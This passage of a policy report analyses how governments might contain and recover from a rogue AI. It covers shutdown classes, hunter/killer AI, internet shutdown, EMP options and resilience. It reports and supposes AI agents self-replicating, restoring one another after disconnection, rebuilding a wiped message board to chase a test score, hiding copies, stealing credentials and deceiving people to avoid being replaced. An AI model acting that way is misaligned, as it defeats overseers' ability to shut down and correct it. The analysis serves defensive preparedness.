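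Engineers could reduce this danger by restarting machines in a restricted safe mode and examining them before allowing normal use. They might also use another AI system to search for hidden copies. The surest method would be to replace the affected computers and networks or never reconnect them, but Gruetzemacher considers this unlikely except after a catastrophe.

Long restrictions cause harm of their own. A country might cope for a day without its main cloud-computing services but face food shortages after two weeks. The harm can therefore depend as much on how long it takes to search for copies as on the decision to disconnect.

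### An invented incident

Suppose several medical suppliers use AI agents based on the same model to order stock and plan deliveries to hospitals. One Monday, the agents begin renting extra servers and starting copies of themselves. By evening they have used up the spare capacity of a commercial data centre, and deliveries are late. When one supplier disconnects its agent, another supplier's agent restores it from a backup.

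The cause might be an accident in which each agent has learned to keep deliveries moving and treats a missing partner as a fault to repair. As more copies compete for the same servers, everything slows down, so the agents rent more servers. Or a model might be deliberately using the suppliers' accounts to keep itself running. The first day's records could look the same in both cases.

The first steps do not depend on the answer. An automatic limit could stop the agents from renting more servers, and the company that owns the data centre could suspend the suppliers' accounts, both of which are class 0 measures. If copies then appeared in several countries, governments might order cloud companies to shut down every affected site, a class 1 measure. Cutting the power to whole regions, a class 2 measure, would harm hospitals far more than the late deliveries had.

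On Tuesday the hospitals ask for their deliveries to resume, and how engineers restore service now depends on the cause. If it was an accident, they can stop the agents from restoring one another and restart them quickly. If it was an adversary, they need to find its hidden copies and cancel any credentials it has stolen before they reconnect anything.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important but does not explain how to do it, and the framework leaves out detection and verification. One of the accidental categories even consists of AI systems whose interactions resemble an adversary's actions. For class 2, Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone acts, but says officials may be unable to get it quickly.

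Officials might still be able to make a good decision without knowing the system's intentions. The numbers below are invented and show the total days of disruption that would follow from three ways of handling the restart:

| | If accidental | If adversarial | Average, if the chance of an adversary is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart everything after one day | 1 | 60 | 6.9 |
| Restart gradually in safe mode | 3 | 12 | 3.9 |
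| Stay offline for ten days and search | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With these figures, a gradual restart is the best choice whenever the chance of an adversary is between 4% and 78%. Officials who disagree strongly about the system's goals could therefore agree on what to do next.

But this result assumes that a hostile system would reveal itself during the gradual restart. If it instead waited until normal service returned, the gradual restart would have no advantage over an immediate one, and officials would have to choose between restarting at once and staying offline to search. Staying offline would be better if the chance that the system was hostile was above about 15%, provided ten days was long enough to find every copy.

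It may also help to ask whether the system adapts, rather than what its goal is. Gruetzemacher treats adversaries differently because they work against countermeasures, while accidental problems should stop when people break the connection that causes them. Engineers can test this by breaking the connection. OpenAI's agents adapted in July by replacing the message board that OpenAI had wiped, so a simple circuit-breaker would have been the wrong tool, even though the agents were only pursuing a good test score. If a system stops, the test is less conclusive, since the system might have stopped on purpose.

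### Sending AI against AI

Shutting down particular data centres may not be enough if a hostile system has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025) examined three last-resort options in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer chose options that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. The paper assumes an imminent and catastrophic threat from a system that may be able to survive without human maintenance. It describes the conditions each option would need to work but gives no numerical probabilities of success.

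One option is to send specialised AI against the hostile system. This could be "digital vermin", programs that spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the hostile system. They would need to break into computers and change themselves fast enough to keep competing. People would also want a way to switch them off afterwards, but the hostile system might find and use it.

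The other form is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete copies of the hostile system. It would need to be skilled enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, yet still be controllable by people. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict, because limits that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. The hunter would have one important advantage, since governments could give it whole data centres while its opponent had to steal computing power.

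Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. The events of 2026 make part of it more believable, because AI agents have broken into well-defended systems without human help. They also show why building a hunter is dangerous. OpenAI lost track of agents that were only taking a test, and a hunter would have permission to break into computers worldwide. Even if the vermin worked perfectly, they would slow down or disable machines that hospitals and emergency services use.

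Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would use such tools mainly to remove a system that people had already contained, because their effects are too slow and uncertain for a first response.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop a hostile system from spreading and to keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt a shutdown.

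One option is to interfere with routing. The internet consists of many separate networks that continually exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network operators withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To arrange this, the US government would need control of almost all of these operators, most of which are probably based abroad. Smaller networks might still provide other routes, which a capable AI could find.

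Another option is to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government might be able to do this with its allies. But other computers keep temporary copies of the information, so most searches for an address would fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed, so the shutdown might hinder the people responding more than the AI.

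The last is to disconnect the equipment. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting the whole internet in time would be physically impossible. Satellites and private links between companies would remain, and even a partial attempt would be an immense task.

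Partial disruption could still be useful because slower connections could delay the spread of new copies. Copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Slower connections would do little to stop existing copies from exchanging short messages.

Shutting down the internet by any of the three methods would cause severe harm. Banks, traffic control, emergency services, the armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants all rely on it to some extent, as would the people coordinating the response. None of the methods would delete any copies of the hostile system, so someone would still have to find and remove them without the internet.

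### An electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates a sudden voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre conductor would pick up about 500 volts, which could destroy small electronic parts connected to it.

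The effect of a pulse would vary a great deal. A windowless building with metal walls can reduce its strength tenfold, and the large data centres that governments would most want to hit are probably among the better protected. Vermeer sees no way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

A single weapon would also cover a limited area, because the pulse is close to full strength over only roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take about 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that would take.

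An electromagnetic pulse attack could easily hurt people more than the AI. It would probably damage electricity networks, which people need to survive and to fight back. An AI with protected robots or backups might recover before people did. The attack would also look exactly like the beginning of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. If officials know which data centres the AI is using, cutting their power would be far less dangerous.

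Vermeer suggests that the three options might work better together, for example by deploying specialised AI first and then disrupting the internet to stop the hostile system from spreading again. The specialised AI would have to go first if it depends on the internet, because it could not reach new machines after a shutdown.

The paper's pessimistic conclusions apply mainly to sudden action by one country. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the system. Several governments that had agreed in advance how to shut down the sites they controlled would have better choices than the three in the paper. Vermeer recommends this kind of planning and more research, but emphasizes most the need to prevent such a system from spreading.

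### Being able to manage without the system

Governments can also prepare by making a shutdown easier to live through. Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing in AI.

Backup communications would let officials, power companies and hospitals coordinate if the ordinary networks were compromised or switched off. Trained staff could operate water pumps and electrical equipment by hand. Stocks of food and medicine would give suppliers time to recover. But these preparations would not be enough if hospitals could work without a suspect system for only three days and the search for hidden copies took two weeks.

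Gruetzemacher distinguishes this from a second kind of resilience, which aims to keep it always possible to regain control. Robots could need regular permission from a computer that people control, and this requirement could be built into the hardware so that no software could remove it. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches that nobody can bypass over a network, and restarting a station would require two people to be present. Work at RAND on the physical and mathematical limits of computing supports the idea that some defences could hold even against a system much more intelligent than people.

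Both kinds of preparation help even when nobody has identified the attacker. Manual controls are useful after a storm or a foreign cyberattack as well as during a loss of control. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* extends this argument to superintelligent AI. Defences that could stop such a system from doing harm would also protect against a criminal or hostile state whose AI followed instructions. They would make freely downloadable models less dangerous too, which no shutdown order can do.

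Defenders have to protect every important system, because an attacker needs to find only one they have overlooked. Better technical defences may also lead a hostile AI to try persuading or deceiving people instead, and a switch that takes two people to operate is safe only if those people resist. Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defences would deter a system from attempting a takeover. They might deter one that had time to wait, but, as Gruetzemacher also recognises, a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

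Resilience cannot find or remove a system that has already escaped, but it gives people more time to search, which may take months. It is also expensive to maintain, because spare equipment needs testing and staff forget how to do work that AI normally does for them. If a hospital has not run without its software for several years, its manual procedure may no longer work. Regular practice would show how long each service could last once disconnected, which a minister would need to know before ordering the disconnection.
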